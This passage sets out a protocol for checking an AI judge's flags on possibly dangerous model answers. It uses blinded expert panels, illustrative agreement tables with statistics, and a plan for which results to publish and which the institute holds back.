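7. Three new experts without ties to the developer regrade every answer that anyone flagged, mixed with 40 that nobody did. They do not know which is which.

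The first panel's results might look like this:

| Experts who flagged the answer | Judge had flagged it | Judge had not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 96 | 140 |
| One | 13 | 3 | 16 |
| Two | 13 | 1 | 14 |
| Three | 30 | 0 | 30 |

A reader can calculate several measures of agreement from this table without learning anything about weapons. Pairs of experts agreed 90% of the time, Fleiss' kappa is 0.71, and when one expert flagged an answer, another also flagged it 78% of the time. A majority of experts confirmed 43 of the judge's 100 flags. Sixty answers have at least one flag, so the second panel would grade 100, which would take 25 hours per expert. If the graders are already cleared and available, both panels could finish within two weeks.

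The protocol estimates the overall rate much less precisely. The majority flagged only one answer that the judge had passed, but that scales up to an estimated 38 such answers among the 3,800 unflagged ones, with a 95% interval of about 1 to 200. An evaluator whose red line is a percentage would have to grade many more of the unflagged answers.

| Public | Held by the institute for later panels |
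|---|---|
| General questions in the rubric, with a harmless example | Full rubric and reference sources |
| Graders' qualifications, ties to the developer and recruitment | Graders' names, matched to codes |
| The table of votes, before and after step 6 | Every grader's answer to every item, with reasons |
| Agreement, repeatability and the second panel's votes | All 4,000 outputs |
| The judge's version and the rubric's fingerprint | The judge's prompts and logs |

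The developer and the institute should also agree beforehand on what counts as confirmation. For example, they could require that the second panel's majority flag at least half of the answers that the first panel's majority flagged. If the results could attract attackers, the institute can hold back the public column until the developer has fixed the problem, but it should set a publication date when it receives the scores.
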